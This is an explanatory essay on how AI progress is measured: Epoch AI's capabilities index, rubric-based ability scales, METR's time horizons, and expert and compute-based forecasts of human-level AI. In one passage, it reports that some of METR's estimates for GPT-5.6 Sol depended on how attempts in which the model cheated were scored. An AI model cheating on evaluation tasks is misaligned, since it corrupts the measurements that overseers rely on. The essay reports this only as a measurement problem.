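| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

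These values come from Epoch AI's data on the index's frontier. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The intervals are narrow enough to separate models released a year apart, but not the leading models of a single summer. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored between 161 and 163, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

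A long series on one scale should show changes in the speed of progress, which single benchmarks hide. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best models' capabilities, and the lines met in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 units a year before that date to 0.689 afterwards, an increase of 95 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* updates the result with later models and reports a 90 per cent acceleration.

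Ho and colleagues had set the threshold for detecting an acceleration at a doubling, so this result fell just short. When they tested the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an article about the paper, adds that real accelerations may be gradual, while the method looks for a single break.

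Later data make a false alarm less likely. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The best models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. GPT-4's interval is wide, so the earlier pace is uncertain, but even if GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of that interval, the rise to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been only about 7 points a year.

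The starting point matters more. LLaMA-65B, which Meta released less than three weeks before GPT-4, has an ECI of only 109.7. GPT-4 was well ahead of most models of its time, so any trend that begins with it will look slow at first. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, but by 40 per cent and in October. Progress probably did speed up around then, though the size of the increase is far less certain, and an acceleration in April can't have come from reasoning models that appeared in September.

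### Whether equal steps on the scale are equal

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. This property comes from the equation the researchers chose. Suppose we replace every capability $C$ with $c = e^{C}$ and every difficulty $D$ with $d = e^{D}$. The equation becomes

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{c^{a}}{c^{a}+d^{a}},$$

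which predicts exactly the same scores. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year on the old scale is growth of 73 per cent a year on the new one. Progress that looks constant on one scale looks exponential on the other, and no benchmark result can show which is right. The order of the models is the same on both scales, as are their predicted scores, but whether progress is speeding up may depend on which scale we use.

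A good reason to prefer the original form, though, is that its unit has a definite meaning, which a percentage point lacks. With a slope of 1, each unit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, wherever the model starts. Capability on this scale also rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute and with the logarithm of the time horizon, although neither went into the fit. These relationships make the scale convenient for forecasting, but they don't prove that its steps are equal amounts of progress, because taking logarithms of compute and time is also a choice. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, but it warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

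The equation also assumes that scores can range from zero to 100 per cent, but lucky guesses can keep them above zero and faulty answer keys can keep them below 100. When a benchmark is new, nearly all its scores are close to zero, so we can infer from them that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. If so, the forecast dates for models passing those tests are too late.

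### What combining benchmarks can't fix

Combining many benchmarks averages out their separate errors but not the ones they share. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks are often unrealistic and leave out much economically useful work. Twenty benchmarks whose errors correlate at 0.3 contain only about as much information as three independent ones, by the formula for correlated tasks given earlier.

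New benchmarks also tend to cluster around the abilities of current models, because developers want tests that distinguish between those models. An item response model can correct for this clustering in difficulty, since it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope, but it can't correct for kinds of work that nobody tests. If AI improves quickly at competition mathematics and slowly at managing a project, and the data include only the mathematics, the index will rise quickly.

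The results also depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Because the method uses average scores instead of answers to individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives its questions about twice the weight. Ho and colleagues would prefer to work with individual answers, but many developers don't publish them.

Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, since these results are published whether or not the model does well. It also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that some evidence suggests this is more common among openly released models. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that coverage of smaller models is patchier because Epoch AI gives priority to the leading ones. Researchers can give more weight to benchmarks they trust,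 or leave others out, but the result then depends on their judgement of which benchmarks to trust.

### One ability or several

When we rate a model's capability with a single number, we assume that a model that is better at one thing is better at everything. The prediction errors in Ho and colleagues' fit show where this assumption fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

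Factor analysis and related methods reduce a table of scores to the fewest underlying dimensions that can account for it. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of this kind, in which Greg Burnham used nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variation between models. The first was close to the ECI's general capability. The second, which he called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Claude models.

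The large first component is good evidence that one number can summarise today's scores, but weaker evidence that models have one underlying ability. Among children aged three to fifteen, height and vocabulary would correlate strongly because both grow with age, and a factor analysis would find one dominant dimension. Among children of the same age, though, height would barely predict vocabulary. Language models may be similar, because newer ones usually have more compute and better training, which improve many skills at once. If so, the index will keep working as long as developers improve those skills together, but will mislead if they start to specialise.

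People are harder to place on this scale than AI systems. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post that adds human results to the data, points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. Such a benchmark would need a low difficulty to fit the human scores and a high one to fit the AI scores. The post therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. A single-ability index can track progress between models but still give a poor estimate of how far AI is from human level.

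The choice of tests can change how the best models compare on a single scale. In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis changed its index twice in a week. The index averages scores instead of fitting an item response model, but it also reduces uneven abilities to one number. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61 when Astra was released. Four days later, after the company had dropped a saturated science test and added new tests, the lead was 57 to 55. Three days after that, with further tests of software work and office automation, the two models were tied at 53.

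Astra's apparent progress over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed even more between versions. In OpenAI's launch table, which used the oldest of the three versions, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9. On the newest version, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead. The two versions used different mixtures of tasks, so the size of the advance depended on which mixture readers cared about.

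Which of two models scores higher can depend on the test. In Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, Astra leads by 12 points on scientific computing tasks and 10 on office automation, but trails by about 8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a later Anthropic model as similarly uneven. It wrote six games for a tiny programmable keyboard from a single prompt, but fell well behind people in parts of many tasks. An employer choosing a model for one job should look at results for that kind of job.

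Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index, which preserves some of the detail that a single index loses. For example, a model with a general index of 155 might have a mathematics index of 160, meaning that it does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. But a model needs results on only two benchmarks in a field to get a score, so a quirk in one of them can have a large effect.

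### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Item response models infer a task's difficulty from which AI models succeed at it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that the results depend on which AI models and benchmarks are in the sample. They note that the factors researchers found in language models changed within a few months as new models were added to the data. Epoch AI acknowledges that adding new results can slightly shift even old models' scores.

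Zhou and colleagues instead rate what each question demands, before looking at any model's answer. They wrote 18 rubrics covering abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds, with levels from 0 to "5 or above" and example questions at each level. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. They also rated how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, because getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, even though it doesn't require better arithmetic.

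GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with levels that five people had agreed on. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they used only questions that required no other ability at a higher level, and plotted the model's success rate at each level of that knowledge. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

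Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of the hardest of those questions would lower the model's average score to below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each difficulty level would be the same. The rubrics thus remove the distortion caused by choosing more hard or easy questions.

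They also show what benchmarks measure. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable ability in most of the other areas. Several tests of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of difficulty to register much improvement. Increasing model size mainly added knowledge, while training models to reason step by step improved their logic and mathematics, a difference that a single index would hide.

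The strongest evidence for the approach is that the ratings help predict success on unfamiliar tasks. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would get it right. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would a benchmark average, because it gives every question the same chance.

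On new questions from familiar tasks, the program scored 0.84, level with a language model specially trained to make the predictions. On tasks left out of training, the program scored 0.81 and the language model 0.79. On whole benchmarks left out of training, the program's score fell to 0.75, though the alternatives' scores fell further. Once the ratings existed, training the program took four seconds for each model tested, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model. *Scales++* (2025) has since used most of the same ratings to pick small sets of questions that can stand in for a full benchmark.

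Zhou and colleagues call their scales absolute because a model's measured ability doesn't depend on other models' results. But the unit isn't a natural one, since people decided what separates level 3 from level 4, and that step may not be as large as the one from 4 to 5. The unit now depends on the rubrics instead of the choice of questions, which is an improvement because anyone can read and criticise a rubric.

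The question set can also saturate, even if the scales have no upper limit. OpenAI's o1 got 84 per cent of the questions right, and the best models often succeeded at the highest level. To complete the models' curves, the researchers assumed that success would fall to zero at level 20 and gave that assumption half the weight in the fit. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend heavily on an assumed result at an untested level. Adding questions at levels 7 and 8 would replace part of that assumption with data. It would hardly change the estimates for weaker models, which would fail nearly all the new questions.

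## Measuring tasks by the time they take people

Everyone understands an hour of work, unlike a level on a rubric, which means something only to people who have read the rubric. METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. It then describes an AI system by its time horizon, the length of task that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent.

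A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a system can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes 3 seconds, and fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and greatly speeding up a tool for testing financial trades takes 8 hours.

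The researchers then timed more than 800 attempts by professionals with an average of about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. This leaves out many attempts at the longer tasks, where people succeeded in only 286 of 558. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time.

Each AI system made about eight attempts at every task. An attempt counted as a success or a failure, and where a task had a continuous score, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance. For each system they fitted the curve

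$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the task's length in human time, $h$ is the system's 50 per cent time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half. This is the item response equation from the previous section, with $\log h$ as the capability and $\log t$ as the difficulty. But the difficulty now comes from timing people instead of from the models' results, and the slope belongs to the AI system instead of the benchmark.

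The slope determines how far apart the 50 and 80 per cent horizons are. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so $(289/27)^{\beta} = 4$, which gives a slope $\beta$ of 0.585. With that slope, halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. The table compares Claude Opus 4.5 with a hypothetical model that has the same 50 per cent horizon but a slope of 1.

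| Task length for a person | Success, slope 0.585 | Success, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 72 minutes | 69% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 23% |

Opus 4.5 is less reliable than the hypothetical model on short tasks and more successful on long ones. In general, the 80 per cent horizon is $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$, where $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon. The 50 per cent horizon was four to six times as long as the 80 per cent horizon in Kwa and colleagues' data, and nearly eleven times as long for Opus 4.5.

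Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Why the metric moves when a count of jobs would not

Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025), which is nearly 12 doublings. A count of the jobs that AI could take over would have missed almost all of this growth. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the AI agents of the time couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

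The metric can measure early progress because its tasks cover a wide range of difficulty. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for models released in 2025. METR combined three sets of tasks and used human time to put them on one scale. In the earlier model of superhuman counts, this is equivalent to deliberately spreading the thresholds widely, so that some were always close to what current systems could do.

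Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as a milestone, partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. Getting from GPT-2's two seconds to one month takes about 18 doublings. When o3 had completed nearly 12 of them, a count of finished month-long projects would still have been zero, with no trend to extrapolate. At one doubling every seven months, the remaining doublings would take a little under four years. The researchers' extrapolation reaches the milestone in mid-2029, or in 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continues. Neither date accounts for future changes in the trend or for differences between the test tasks and real work, which the researchers consider the larger uncertainties.

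### How fast time horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 per cent horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 per cent horizon doubled every 204 days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR retested 14 models and kept its earlier estimates for those released before 2023.

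| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth in one year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, largely because METR changed the tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The measured speed of progress therefore still depends on which tasks METR includes, even though the unit is an hour of human work.

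Growth since 2024 is faster than the long-run average on both sets of tasks, so the revision probably did not cause the acceleration. The exact rate is much less certain because it depends on a few leading models.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction equals about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The recent doubling times in the table are therefore probably a little too short.

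The figures below combine METR's January estimates, which predate the correction, with later ones. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
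| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours |

Some higher figures are conversions from other scales. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. The estimate assumes that the relation between the index and time horizons holds beyond the range METR could measure.

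### What happens when the tasks run out

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes to locate the 50 per cent point precisely. Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had, so the results did little to limit how high the estimate could go. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

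The overall trend is less uncertain than these wide intervals for individual models. If the sample happens to contain tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too high, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any one model's value. This reasoning is weaker when only the newest models succeed at the longest tasks, because an error in those tasks shifts only the end of the line.

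Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to spend days on each attempt. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that Mythos Preview hadn't exhausted the test, because it had passed only a 50 per cent bar and the test could still measure plenty of improvement at 80 or 95 per cent. He is right about 80 per cent, where Naam gives the model's horizon as 4 hours, well inside the range of the tasks. A developer who cares about reliability should look at that figure anyway. But the 80 per cent horizon will reach the same limit after another two doublings.

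In June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures raises the fitted curve, and where there are few long tasks, a small number of such decisions can move the 50 per cent point a long way. The two higher estimates also lie far beyond the longest task in the original set, so they depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR did not consider any of the three robust.

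METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks, with estimates of how long they take people, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It also added more open-ended work, in response to a long-standing objection to the original tasks.

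### Well-specified tasks and other kinds of work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions, and a program can score the results. Lee points out that at work, goals may change during a project, tasks often involve other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unrealistic that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He draws on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, which also includes loose limits on resources and few penalties for mistakes.

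Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that messiness lowers the time horizon without slowing its growth. But even the messiest tasks were marked automatically, so the result may not extend to work that needs human judgement. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of by an algorithm.

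The November update included two tests of judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff assessed, and scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful and that the models scored the arguments less well than people did. Two tests can't establish a trend, but they support the view that time horizons on automatically marked tasks overstate models' ability at work that requires judgement.

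OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports estimated success rates for the company's agents on its own research work. Between March and October 2026, these rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's equation to the midpoints of these two groups gives a 50 per cent horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the curve became flatter. These horizons are rough because the calculation extends a curve from two groups of long tasks to much shorter ones.

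Naam also puts OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon at 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks, and Google's at about nine. He calculates that horizons predicted from benchmark results are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He concludes that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, which may be one reason why AI systems with long horizons haven't automated many jobs. But the comparison also depends on whose working time each figure uses.

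Time horizons differ between fields as well. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and operating a computer, though the data for many of them were less reliable. The horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in one kind of work is a hundredth of its horizon in another, and both double every seven months, the first is almost four years behind. A horizon of 12 hours in software therefore isn't a general measure of the work AI can do.

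### Contractors, insiders and the length of a task

METR times people who are skilled but new to the task, like a freelance contractor or a new employee. Someone who already knows the project may be much faster. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make a few real changes to METR's own software. AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If the same ratio applied to Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who already knows the project.

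Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased group of its peers. Such a sample could bias the results in either direction. Most of the people timed had attended leading universities, and if they work faster than typical programmers, METR's horizons are shorter than a more typical group would have produced. But they were also unfamiliar with the projects, which makes the horizons longer, and METR thinks its task lengths are probably too long overall.

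If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. If all the human times were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and AI would reach a given horizon 3.3 doublings later than expected, a delay of just under two years at the 2019–2025 rate. The choice of people therefore has fairly little effect on the trend, as long as the ratio between different groups' times is the same for short and long tasks.

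When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, they had to rely on annotators' estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who knew the code. For the easiest tasks, these estimates were especially low compared with the times contractors actually took. This lowered the time horizons of weaker models, which could do only easy tasks, and made later progress look faster. Measured this way, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The researchers think the timing error may explain the difference.

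### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

A task may take people an hour because it requires a difficult idea, a lot of reading, or a lot of routine code. The first kind might be very hard for an AI system and the other two easy. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the quality of METR's tasks but considers human time a flawed basis for comparing them. One of his examples is a payment-processing program with a specification of about 3,000 words. People took nearly 24 hours to write the program, but that number doesn't show which part of the work was difficult.

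METR's definition of a task doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or AI agents could share the work. In a long task, such as debugging a complex system, later steps must depend on earlier ones.

The best evidence for using human time is that it predicts how well models do on average. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the logarithm of human time explained 83 per cent of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate. Human time is much less useful for predicting how one model will do on one task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its time horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, it would have succeeded on roughly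 half its attempts at each task. An employer with a particular two-hour task would learn more by trying the model on it than by looking up the model's time horizon.

The relation between time and difficulty is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises close to steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

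This could explain part of the fast growth in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the revised tasks, and o1, released in December, had one of about 40 minutes. That is three doublings, mostly in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

The horizon kept growing fast after models left that range. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it went from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every 100 days. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be about 146 days, still well below the 207 days measured for 2019 to 2025.

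## Estimating the remaining distance from inputs

Time horizons and capability scales measure the progress AI has made, but forecasters also want to know how much remains before it reaches human level. Some have asked researchers what fraction of that distance their field has covered. Others estimate how much computing power, data and improvement in methods a human-level system would require, and how quickly developers are acquiring these inputs.

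### Asking experts for a fraction

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson guessed that research on probabilistic reasoning, the area of AI he knew best, had gone 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, without speeding up. At that pace, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

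Over the next five years, Hanson asked more than a dozen other researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfields had covered in the previous twenty years. He wanted them to judge each field by its definition from twenty years earlier, because redefining a field around its later successes would make its progress look greater. The answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* range from under 0.5 per cent, for systems that give explanations people can understand, to 20 per cent, for natural language processing. Two researchers replied that programs for constraint satisfaction, which find values that meet a set of conditions, had reached or passed human level twenty years before.

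AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates these answers linearly and gets a median of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5 per cent in 2012 gives that figure, because if 5 per cent of the progress took 20 years, all of it would take 400, and 28 of those years had passed by 2020. An answer of 10 per cent would have given 172 years. Changing the answer from 5 to 10 per cent therefore shortens the estimate by 200 years, and few people could justify one answer over the other.

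The 2016 survey of AI researchers discussed earlier included a similar question. Respondents said how many years they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. Extrapolating from their answers to a date for human-level AI assumes that the pace stays constant and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

| Respondents | Median years from 2020 to human level |
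|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area (8 people) | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38 people) | 86 |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107 people) | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years (69 people) | 24 |

Eight people are too few to establish much, but the pattern is what we would expect if progress had been speeding up, as 67 per cent of the 2016 respondents thought it had. Suppose a field's ability doubles every five years and is now at 10 per cent of human level. If the doubling continues, the field will reach human level in about 17 years. Someone who joined 20 years ago, when the field was at 0.6 per cent, has seen it cover 9.4 per cent of the distance that remained then. At that average rate, the rest would take another 192 years. Someone who joined five years ago has seen it cover 5.3 per cent of the distance that remained then, and at that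 rate the rest would take another 90 years. Both describe the past accurately, but the longer-serving person's average includes more of the slow years.

AI Impacts points out that the figure of 36 years matches the 2016 respondents' direct forecasts, whose median was also 2056. The match is only limited reassurance, because asking for the direct forecasts in other ways gave less consistent dates. Two individual answers imply dates that look far too late, given what language models can now do. Claire Cardie's 20 per cent for natural language processing, given in 2013, implies human-level performance in 2093, and Henry Kautz's 10 per cent for language, given in 2016, implies 2196. Kautz had also noticed an acceleration in the previous five years, which a straight-line extrapolation leaves out.

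### Counting in years or in inputs

Two critics of Hanson's method used an investment to illustrate the problem. If $1 grows by 10 per cent a year, it takes about 241.6 years to reach $10 billion. On reaching $1 billion after 217.4 years, the investor might feel 10 per cent of the way there and multiply by ten to estimate a total of 2,174 years. That is nine times the actual total, and only about 24 years remain.

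The investor could instead measure progress by the logarithm of wealth, which divides the path from $1 to $10 billion into ten equal steps, each a tenfold increase. The first step, to $10, takes about 24 years, and multiplying that by ten now gives the right total time. Experts who judge AI's progress by what it can visibly do may be like an investor counting dollars. Their fractions may also behave like the count of superhuman tasks, which stays low until AI nears a cluster of human thresholds.

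The critics then asked how much computing power Hanson's extrapolation implies. If progress is to continue at its past pace for 372 years, its causes have to continue too. Over the twenty years before 2012, the compute available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. Extending the world economy's growth of 3.5 per cent a year multiplies the money available by more than $10^5$. Extending the fall in the price of computation, tenfold every 7.7 years, multiplies the compute each dollar buys by $10^{48}$. Together, these give about $10^{53}$ times more compute. GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, so on this extrapolation human-level AI would need about $10^{76}$ FLOP.

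By comparison, Erdil (2025) estimates in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that at most $10^{45}$ FLOP of useful computation could have taken place during evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without any planning, so a requirement $10^{31}$ times larger is very hard to believe.

The shorter extrapolations have a milder form of the same problem, and how serious it is depends on which past trend you extend. Over 36 years, the growth rates just given multiply compute by about $10^5$. But the largest training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, compute would grow by a factor of $10^{25}$ over the same period, which would also take it above Erdil's limit for evolution.

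Hanson has an answer to part of this. He has expressed three centuries as about twenty doublings of the world economy, and has argued that AI would advance faster in calendar time if the economy grew faster. He has also suggested that better algorithms come largely from better hardware, which lets researchers try ideas that used to require too much computation. These views are consistent, but they commit him to the enormous compute requirement.

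A better defence is that compute may not have been the bottleneck. If researchers in 1992 lacked the right ideas, unlimited compute might not have helped them, and the thousandfold growth in compute would not explain the 5 per cent. Years of research might then be a reasonable unit. This was easier to believe in 2012 than it is now, because the capability of language models has risen roughly in line with the logarithm of their training compute.

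The critics concluded that experts' fractions will rise fastest near the end. In their example, a chimpanzee has more than a tenth as much brain tissue as a person, and chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 per cent of evolution's history. Yet few people would rate an AI system with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90 per cent of the way to human level. This is a good reason to distrust a straight line through experts' fractions, but it doesn't supply a better forecast. The investor can use a logarithmic scale because the $10 billion target is known, whereas nobody knows how much compute human-level AI needs.

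### A target taken from the brain

Erdil accepts that extrapolation works for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but tasks it can't do at all have no trend to extend. He reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that lists what AI could and couldn't do but omits programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation. He makes a similar complaint about Daron Acemoglu's economic forecast, which a later section discusses.

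Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that a system with certain resources can do everything people do. He estimates that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about $10^9$ seconds, so learning up to that age takes about $10^{24}$ operations. The learning algorithm must be much smaller than 100 megabytes, because the genome has to hold it, and evolution must have found it with much less than $10^{45}$ operations. The system also needs as much data as a person takes in while growing up.

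This is an argument about what resources would be enough, and a different design might need less. Erdil thinks developers already have enough compute and, for most tasks, enough data. The claim about compute is fairly safe, because the largest training runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, a hundred times the lifetime figure. Even if the brain performs $10^{16}$ operations a second, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated in 1999, those runs would still exceed the resulting lifetime total. Developers still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's.

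To put a date on finding one, Erdil treats the search as a matter of compute. He assumes that developers have so far spent between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ FLOP, that success will come somewhere below $10^{45}$, and that each tenfold increase in between is equally likely to bring it. If the total spent grows from $10^s$ by a factor of $g$ by 2030, the chance of success by then is

$$P = \frac{\log_{10} g}{45 - s}.$$

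Erdil expects $g$ to be about 1,000, or three tenfold steps.

| Compute spent so far | Grows 100-fold | Grows 1,000-fold | Grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
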